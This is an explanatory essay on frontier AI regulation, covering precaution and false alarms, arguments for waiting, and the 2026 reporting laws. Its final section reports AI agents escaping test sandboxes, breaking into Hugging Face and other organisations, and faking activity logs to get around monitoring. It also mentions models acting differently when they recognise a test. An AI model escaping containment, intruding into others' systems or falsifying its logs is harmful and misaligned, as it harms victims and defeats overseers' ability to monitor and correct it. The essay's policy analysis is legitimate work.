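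The saccharin label did little harm, since people could still buy the sweetener. The delay over irradiation may have done more harm, because irradiation kills bacteria that cause food poisoning. American officials later estimated that treating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

### Counting the false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms may seem low. They wrote their chapter for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of mostly ignored warnings, to test the claim that the precautionary principle leads to a lot of needless regulation. Under that principle, governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain.

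They searched the literature for alleged cases of over-regulation, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a rule and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk wasn't there. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national ones, and then at journal articles. Adding up their list gives these totals:

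| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke were both real risks that some writers had dismissed as scares. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

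Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticized the method as used in an earlier paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He thought the question was excellent but the criteria were poor. For example, he objected that the paper assumed children would swallow contaminated soil and then treated that assumption as evidence that dioxin was a real danger. He argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

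Cox's objection has some merit. The 2013 list still includes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA considers the flavouring generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published all 88 verdicts so that anyone can check them.

The unsettled cases matter even more. Excluding the 11 alarms that led to no regulation, the 7 cases where critics considered only part of the risk and the 6 where reducing one risk could increase another, 64 remain. If every unsettled risk proves real, 4 of the 64 were false alarms, or about 6%. If governments regulated all the unsettled risks and none proves real, 36 were false alarms, or 56%. The study's evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Neither percentage would describe regulation in general, because the list contains only cases that somebody had already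 called excessive.

The definition also leaves out some harms. The false alarm about MMR led British parents to refuse a useful vaccine, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Maynard, who reviewed the agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, points out that companies may abandon good drugs after a worrying early test, in which case nobody will ever know whether those drugs would have been safe.

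Critics say that American precaution about nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that rising costs had already driven utilities away. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. That is good evidence that fear of accidents wasn't the main reason utilities pulled back, though it doesn't rule out some effect. If the critics are even partly right, this case could easily outweigh all four accepted false alarms.

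Recombinant DNA isn't on the list, although most of the NIH guidelines arguably meet the definition of a false alarm. The search missed this famous case, so it probably missed others.

### How far the cases carry over

People choose historical examples after they know the outcome. The European Environment Agency's first volume, in 2001, contained only warnings that people should have heeded. Its editors asked the authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That makes the individual histories fairer but doesn't correct for how the cases were chosen. A better test would take every warning that scientists issued in a given year and follow it for decades. Neither volume does this, and most warnings about harms that never happened are probably forgotten.

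The biologists at Asilomar also controlled the work they wanted to limit. Fairly few laboratories did this research, many relied on the same funder, and the people who called for a pause could stop their own experiments. But companies that compete for customers own most frontier AI, and scientists such as Bengio and Hinton can't pause a training run by agreeing among themselves. In this respect AI is closer to CFCs or tobacco, where scientists warned about products that other people made.

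Even at Asilomar, participants didn't settle who would check that laboratories followed the rules. The organisers had drafted a section on this, but nobody discussed it, so Berg and colleagues left it out of the final statement and attached an outline to their report. The precautions were also designed for accidents. Safer bacteria and air locks do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, and deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI.

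The hazards were easier to measure, too. Researchers could test recombinant bacteria on mice, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Montreal treaty could limit CFCs by weight because more gas meant more damage. Regulators have no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model, and training compute is a poor substitute. CFC makers could also develop other chemicals for most uses, whereas a company told to withdraw its best model may have no safer product that does the same job.

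How quickly governments corrected their rules is probably a better guide for AI than whether each warning proved right. NIH first loosened its guidelines substantially after about two and a half years, and governments tightened the Montreal treaty after less than three. The saccharin label lasted 23 years. The two faster corrections both came under systems with regular reviews and a body responsible for acting on them.

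A promise to review isn't enough, though. The European Commission's guidance says that precautionary measures should be open to review as new data arrive, and that someone should be responsible for producing the data. In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found that legislators didn't follow the guidance consistently.

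## What is the case for waiting for stronger evidence?

People who argue for waiting mostly object to strict rules against disasters that nobody has observed. Few want governments to do nothing, and some support compulsory disclosure and independent audits. So it matters whether each objection applies to a register or a test, or only to a licence or a ban.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, under a new state Board of Frontier Models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing it. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous while giving the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to large models even for the most basic tasks, whether or not anyone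 used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor thought the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough. Both can be true, because a compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But the complaint about basic tasks is weak for general-purpose models, because developers can't know in advance which tasks customers will use them for.

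Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI capabilities are developing. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working on this with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and others. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Li had criticised the bill.

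A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses a compute threshold. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to prevent harm. Newsom seems to have found an imperfect threshold acceptable in a law that required less of companies.

### Marginal risk

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Fortune (2024) called him a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should start from their existing rules for computer systems and add new ones only once they understand AI's marginal risk.

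He points to earlier fears that mostly did not come true. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far more powerful models for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. Others expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes and also concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", according to the list of essays in their *At a glance*.

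The comparison with existing tools is essential, because a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger. But Casado sets an unusually high standard by defining marginal risk as a new *class* of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms did. If a model let the same criminals break into ten times as many hospital computer systems, most people would call that a large marginal risk, but it might not count under his definition, since criminals already break into these systems.

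The evidence has also changed since he wrote. In December 2024 he could fairly say that discussion of marginal risk consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network by itself, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These incidents are direct evidence that models add some risk in hacking, but they don't show how much harm will follow. The evidence on biological weapons is still much weaker.

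In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated*, an undated podcast episode, Casado and two colleagues propose that until AI's marginal risks are clearer, regulation should target harmful uses of AI rather than its development. They argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon obsolete. Existing law would still apply to crimes committed with an AI model, such as fraud.

This approach works best when a user intends harm, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. The proposal also depends on somebody measuring the marginal risks by comparing what people can do with and without a model. This should preferably happen before release, when only the developer can give outsiders access. So the argument from marginal risk supports compulsory evaluations at least as well as it supports delaying restrictions.

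### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) don't object to researchers trying to forecast the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but they don't think governments should restrict anyone based on those forecasts. They see only three ways to justify such a forecast to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events in the past, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Another is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and political decisions, for which no such theory exists.

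That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and people with good forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 remained far apart:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
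| Forecasting experts | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is weak evidence of how well they forecast very rare events, so it would not help a government much in deciding whose forecasts of such events to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event they forecast. One reports it accurately, while the other never reports a chance below 1%, so she would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Under one common scoring rule, the accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better score. This is because very rare events make up a small share of the forecasts, and luck affects the scores much more than the other forecaster's error does.

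That figure is so large partly because the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. Collecting the forecasts would still take a long time, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

This disagreement could change the result of a calculation like the earlier one that favoured early infrastructure. In that invented example, preparation was worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe was above 3.3%. A minister who trusted the more worried AI experts would go ahead, while one who trusted the forecasting experts might not. The experts' estimates of extinction risk don't settle the matter, though, because catastrophes short of extinction are more likely.

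Narayanan and Kapoor add the political principle that a government shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions. Their main example is a ban on releasing a model's weights, which would certainly harm people who benefit from open models in order to prevent a harm that is speculative.

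A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as the essay claims. This reply is persuasive because an official who decides to wait is also relying on a guess, namely that the danger is small or will arrive slowly.

Both sides could still agree on measures that are worth having however large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted policies that also help if it is high. An incident register could do both, because it would record ordinary failures as well as signs of something worse.

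### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal" technology. They apply the word even to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), so it doesn't mean unimportant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects change over decades and calls existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about". According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they argue only against safety laws they consider overly aggressive, such as SB 1047.

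Kapoor and Narayanan applied this view to regulation in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, when nobody has shown that it will happen.
- It restricts companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it.
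- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

The export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline the following month had all three features. A voluntary scheme for testing models before release, still a rumour when they wrote, ranked fairly low on their scale, and they thought it could give defenders useful time to prepare.

Their practical argument is that controlling access to AI gains only a few months. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The methods for building AI are well known, and by their estimate models that anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps approve every release. They would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. That means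 helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix their software flaws, and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

Resilience has worked before. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders use them to fix the flaws. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites, and that the US government has done little to improve resilience against AI. Defenders can also make good use of a few months' warning. If testers know in April which flaws a new model can exploit, a hospital can fix them before an equally capable open model appears in the summer.

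By Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency or auditing, so it was neglecting AI regulation as well as better defences. Its neglect of defences therefore doesn't show that regulation takes effort away from them. The argument that the two compete for experts is more convincing. Few people can find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and those who can could probably also find gaps in a hospital's network. This is a reason to keep audits short and useful, but hardly a reason to oppose a two-page incident report.

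### Rules that harden and tests that reassure

An early rule has to refer to something officials can measure, such as training compute, and the law may keep using that measure after it stops being useful. California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions can only recommend changes. The saccharin label lasted 23 years, so it is realistic to worry that outdated rules will be corrected slowly.

The damage a bad threshold does depends on what it controls. If it determines which models must be registered, it mostly causes needless paperwork, as Casper and colleagues argued, though it can also leave out a dangerous model. If it determines which models need a licence, it may keep a harmless model off the market while allowing a dangerous one to be released without approval.

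Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur and professor at the University of Washington, worries more about politics. In a conversation Schlott recounts in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, he said he was "terrified" of what democracies do when, out of fear, they regulate something they don't understand. He still agreed that AI needs regulation. His worry also counts against waiting, because legislators are likely to be most frightened just after a disaster.

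Official testing, like a badly drawn threshold, could create the "false sense of security" that Newsom described. Officials who hear that a model has passed may stop looking for problems, and customers may give it more access. Tests do miss problems, as Anthropic's did with its experimental model. Newsom offered no evidence that official testing makes people careless, though it probably sometimes does.

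A laboratory can reduce this effect by publishing what it didn't test, as AISI did when it explained that its simulated network had no defenders. A pass mark or certificate leaves out such details, so schemes that certify developers deserve more suspicion than published test results. Incident reports are less likely to give false reassurance, because each one describes a failure. But an annual summary with no incidents could mislead people in states where companies have to report the theft of a model only if somebody gets hurt.

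### Who can afford the rules

Anjney Midha of a16z called SB 1047 a "regressive tax on AI innovation" in an interview published by the firm. Large companies have lawyers and lobbyists who can influence the definitions and meet the requirements, while small companies and academics don't. He predicted that most start-ups would have to leave for friendlier states or countries. Nobody can test this prediction because the bill was vetoed.

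Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a similar argument against current proposals. Its main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The column argues that a federal approval process based on model size would likewise protect Anthropic and OpenAI from new competitors, because an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a start-up can't.

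He gives no measured cost for an audit, and the size of the problem depends on that cost. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, 1% at $500 million, and 0.01% at $50 billion. The cost would badly hurt the $50 million company, but the American state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties. If compliance actually cost $50 million, even a company just above that threshold would spend about 10% of its revenue on it, so measuring the cost would be very useful.

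New competitors needed the airline board's approval, so its example is a good warning about licensing but has little relevance to registers. A co-author of the 2023 white paper writes in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch* that people have reasonably criticised licensing as anti-competitive, and that companies have a clear conflict of interest in setting the details of regulation. She still expects some licensing to be necessary, together with competition rules and legal liability.

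An approval process could rule out open-weight releases even for companies that can easily pay for audits, such as Meta. Townhall's columnist considers Meta the most exposed competitor, but by his own figures it made over $60 billion in profit in a year. A company that releases weights can't withdraw them or monitor every user, so it couldn't comply with an approval process that required either. It could still comply with a duty to test the model and publish the results.

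### Companies that ask for regulation

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, sees most of these proposals as an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reproduces a September post in which he also questions whether METR is independent of Anthropic. In August he had attacked a plan for an industry-run regulator modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because he expected finished models to have to wait in line for a test.

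Support for regulation from Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence for or against regulation. A company would ask for rules if it sincerely feared its own product, but also if it wanted to burden its rivals. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) concludes that AI needs regulation but that these two companies shouldn't write it. The same caution applies to a16z, whose investments could lose value if rules slow start-ups.

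The rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives. Townhall's columnist points out that Amodei's September essay asks for transparency and audits but doesn't mention product liability, which could cost Anthropic a lot. But Amodei also committed his company to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law or for his competitors. Neither fact settles what his motives are, and a selfish company can still be right about a danger.

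*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process. The EU's strict product-liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Under liability, the maker of a harmless product pays nothing. But liability compensates people only after an injury, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Injured people also need evidence of what the company knew, so records and incident reports would make liability work better.

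### The race with China

The Trump administration's main argument is about foreign competition. ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that in September the president acknowledged a need for some regulation but said critics were raising "things that won't happen". "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies consider the leading companies' safety concerns overblown or self-serving.

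Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation on November 19 at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposes "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would limit his objection to international rules.

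The president has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* reports that he signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing such laws for ten years.

The argument is strongest when a country's lead is short. Townhall's columnist puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a foreign rival were equally close, a one-month wait before release would use up a quarter of the lead. A fixed wait would shorten the lead by that month only once, provided the company kept developing new models in the meantime. A growing queue like the one Sacks fears would shorten it further with each release. Sending a form to a regulator should cause almost no delay.

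China also regulates AI, and its companies have become serious competitors under stricter release controls than any American state imposes. Gold (2026) notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, takes a different position from Trump, who wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". Guests on a16z's podcast make the narrower claim that uncertainty about regulation pushes American researchers and start-ups towards Chinese open models. That is plausible for rules on open weights, but the episode's summary gives no figures.

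The administration's conduct weakens its case for waiting. It restricted two Anthropic models in June, and in November it tightened controls on access to advanced chips in five countries. It is evidently willing to intervene when officials see a threat to national security. The lack of rules didn't protect Anthropic from restrictions and made them harder to predict.

### The evidence-first researchers

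"Evidence-based AI policy" became a slogan during the dispute over SB 1047. In 2024 a group of academics, including Dawn Song, proposed a blueprint that would link specific capabilities or harms to specific government responses. A writer at Transformer, an AI policy publication, noted that this closely resembled the if-then commitments safety researchers already favoured. He wanted governments to make companies adopt and keep such commitments, but thought it was too early to dictate their content. He also suspected that some people used "evidence-based" to delay any regulation, and suggested asking them what evidence would change their minds.

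In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 co-authors, among them Li, Song and Narayanan, published a fuller version in *Science*. They wrote that policymakers "should not remain idle" while evidence is limited, and proposed ways to produce more of it:

- Governments should give developers incentives to test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders.
- They should require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials.
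- They should monitor harm after release, with clear rules on who reports what to whom.
- They should protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Companies' terms of service often forbid the jailbreaks that such research needs, so a researcher risks losing her account or being sued.

These recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 objectives of Casper and colleagues, who had criticised the 2024 proposal. The main difference is that the *Science* article would require disclosure but only encourage testing. The article also warns that industries such as tobacco have used demands for evidence to justify inaction. But it leaves the link between evidence and action largely to future work, so it still doesn't specify which result should trigger which restriction.

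Critics have reason to look at industry ties, because at least eight of the 20 authors disclosed positions with technology companies. Sanjeev Arora works part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi is a consultant to Nvidia, Ion Stoica is executive chairman of Databricks, and Li is at her AI start-up, World Labs. All the authors wrote in a personal capacity. The disclosures don't show that any employer influenced the article, and a company would have little obvious reason to want more compulsory disclosure. The same scrutiny should apply to the other side. Townhall's columnist points out that two of Anthropic's investors also finance groups that campaign for AI safety.

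The common ground extends beyond this group. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write with contributors to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Their forecasts are very different, but they agree on transparency from developers, independent audits, and more government capacity to track AI.

### Which measures the objections reach

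| Objection | Registers and reports | Tests and audits | Licences and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the risk | Weak, because the information is useful anyway | Weak | Strong |
| Rules harden around the wrong measure | Moderate, since they may miss dangerous models | Moderate, since tests become too easy | Strong |
| Large firms gain an advantage | Weak if small firms are exempt | Depends on costs nobody has measured | Strong |
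| Official approval gives false assurance | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| The work draws effort from better defences | Weak | Moderate, because experts are scarce | Moderate |
| Stricter countries lose ground | Weak | Depends on the delay | Strong |

The most serious objection to testing is that it can give false assurance, and better tests won't remove that risk entirely. The other objections mostly affect how a government should design tests, whom it should exempt and how long it should make companies wait.

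Someone who accepts all of this may still oppose a register because it could lead to a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to specify where they would stop, and suspect that the demands will otherwise keep growing. That request is fair, and a legislature could partly meet it by stating in the law that creates the register that officials may not use it to block a release without new legislation. The legislature would then have to decide what officials should do if a report described an immediate danger.

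## What has the infrastructure built so far revealed or missed?

Supporters of early infrastructure expect it to produce evidence about frontier AI before a catastrophe happens. The first real test came in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly got into other organisations' computers while developers were testing the agents. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already required frontier developers to report serious incidents, but in the best-known case the public first heard about the incident from the victim.

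### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off their usual safeguards and put them in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. Agents running on these models escaped, and from July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face and downloaded source code and other information. People familiar with the attack said the agents did in hours what would typically take even a talented hacker a couple of weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

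Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model instead. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but did not say whose agent it was.

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that somebody had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible for the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about the attack around July 20, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked to describe them. The account in California's later lawsuit is similar, with OpenAI saying it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

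Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the company reported on August 26 that models under test had reached the internet by May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

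The outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research couldn't examine what had happened in May. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local points out. So the most detailed independent account of the attack doesn't cover what OpenAI knew beforehand or why it continued testing.

### How the other incidents became public

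Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests, according to *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, a November report from the news agency AWP. The table summarizes news reports and official statements about the main incidents. A dash marks details those accounts don't give.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew | What brought it to light |
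|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Around July 20 | Before OpenAI did (FBI) | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | The victim |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | – | – | September | The press |
| Access to a Medicare portal | June 18 | – | September 10 | – | – |
| Claude models get into three outside organisations | From April | – | – | July 30 | Anthropic's own announcement |
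| OpenAI agents act unexpectedly on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | – | – | – | Late September | OpenAI's search of its records |
| Meta's models get into outside systems | – | – | – | By September | Meta's own announcement |
| Google's models get into outside systems | – | – | – | By mid-November | – |

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack within five days because the victim noticed it and chose to publish. Disclosure took longer in the other cases where the dates are known. The government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's announcement covered tests dating back to April. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had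 discovered them.

None of the channels in the last column is a reporting law, and most of the disclosures depended on a company choosing to look for incidents and then talk about them. In September OpenAI published a framework under which it would lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". It was also searching about 50 petabytes of training and test data for signs of unauthorised activity. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the search cost more than $500,000 a day and could take months. At that rate, two days of searching cost more than SB 53's maximum fine for failing to report an incident.

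By the end of September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, which makes its record look worse than that of a company that never searches. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the activity on the two government websites came out after OpenAI's review. In July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from the other developers didn't mean they had none. The Google and Meta cases soon confirmed this.

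### What the reporting laws missed

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

KQED gives two reasons, both slightly too simple. The first is that the law covers only incidents that injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, but a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The second is that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out that deception, and OpenAI's test was about hacking.

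METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This looks a lot like the deception described in the statute, though people could reasonably disagree about whether it showed the required increase in catastrophic risk. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs. But his office stood by its position in September and told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

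The same office said SB 53 didn't apply in July, and Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German cases either. The Medicare access would have had to meet the same definition.

A clear duty to report the July attack would have achieved little anyway. OpenAI realised around July 20 that its agents were responsible, so a report within 15 days would have been due around August 4, two weeks after its public announcement. A report on what its team saw in May could have helped much more. If the law had required developers to report any escape from a test environment, that report would have been due by about June 10, a month before the attack, or by May 29 under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois have chosen.

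Such a report might still have changed nothing. The Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to stop a test, and its staff might not have recognised how serious the signs were, since OpenAI's own staff apparently didn't. But the office could have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem or shared the report with officials who understood it.

The EU's definition is broader, and the Hugging Face attack would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice. It is less clear how the rules apply to an internal test that partly involved unreleased models. The European Commission also couldn't enforce them until August 2, almost three weeks after the attack ended.

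Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress on his record in AI safety, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks SB 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents, partly through compulsory audits. Those audits would have been yearly and could easily have missed a problem that appeared in May and led to an attack in July. But an audit could also have found, well before May, that nobody was watching the test environment closely enough.

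OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, is about monitoring and cybersecurity and doesn't mention reporting incidents to the state. If California adopted only those measures, developers would notice more incidents but could still decide whether to tell anyone.

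### SB 53 in its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the idea behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. The report presents this as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

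California has so far trusted AI developers much more than it has verified what they do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law offered no systematic way to check compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. That is close to what happened in 2026, except that the victim of the largest attack also published its own account.

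Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that officials may share incident reports with the Legislature. If a legislator in her position can't tell whether companies comply, outside researchers are unlikely to find out.

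The California Office of Emergency Services' web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats the requirement that companies send the office summaries of risk from internal use. But testing may not count as "use", so a company might leave out the activity that caused most of the trouble in 2026.

Singer and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 by building its capacity for evaluation, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also say that early choices about how much detail a safety framework needs, and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. The choice about sorting reports may be more urgent, because a low reporting threshold would produce many trivial reports, and officials would have to find the few that matter.

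Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Tino Cuéllar, who helped propose a national registry in 2023, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Readers should know about the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI because the report is about how closely to check those companies, though the moves don't show that it is biased. Chen's move is good for the state, because the office was set up to deal with fires and earthquakes and needs people who understand frontier AI.

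California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, in the clearest attempt at enforcement and the first lawsuit by a state over attacks by AI agents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so the state could still argue under it that OpenAI broke SB 53.

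The older laws may be more useful to the state. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from what he calls risky business practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

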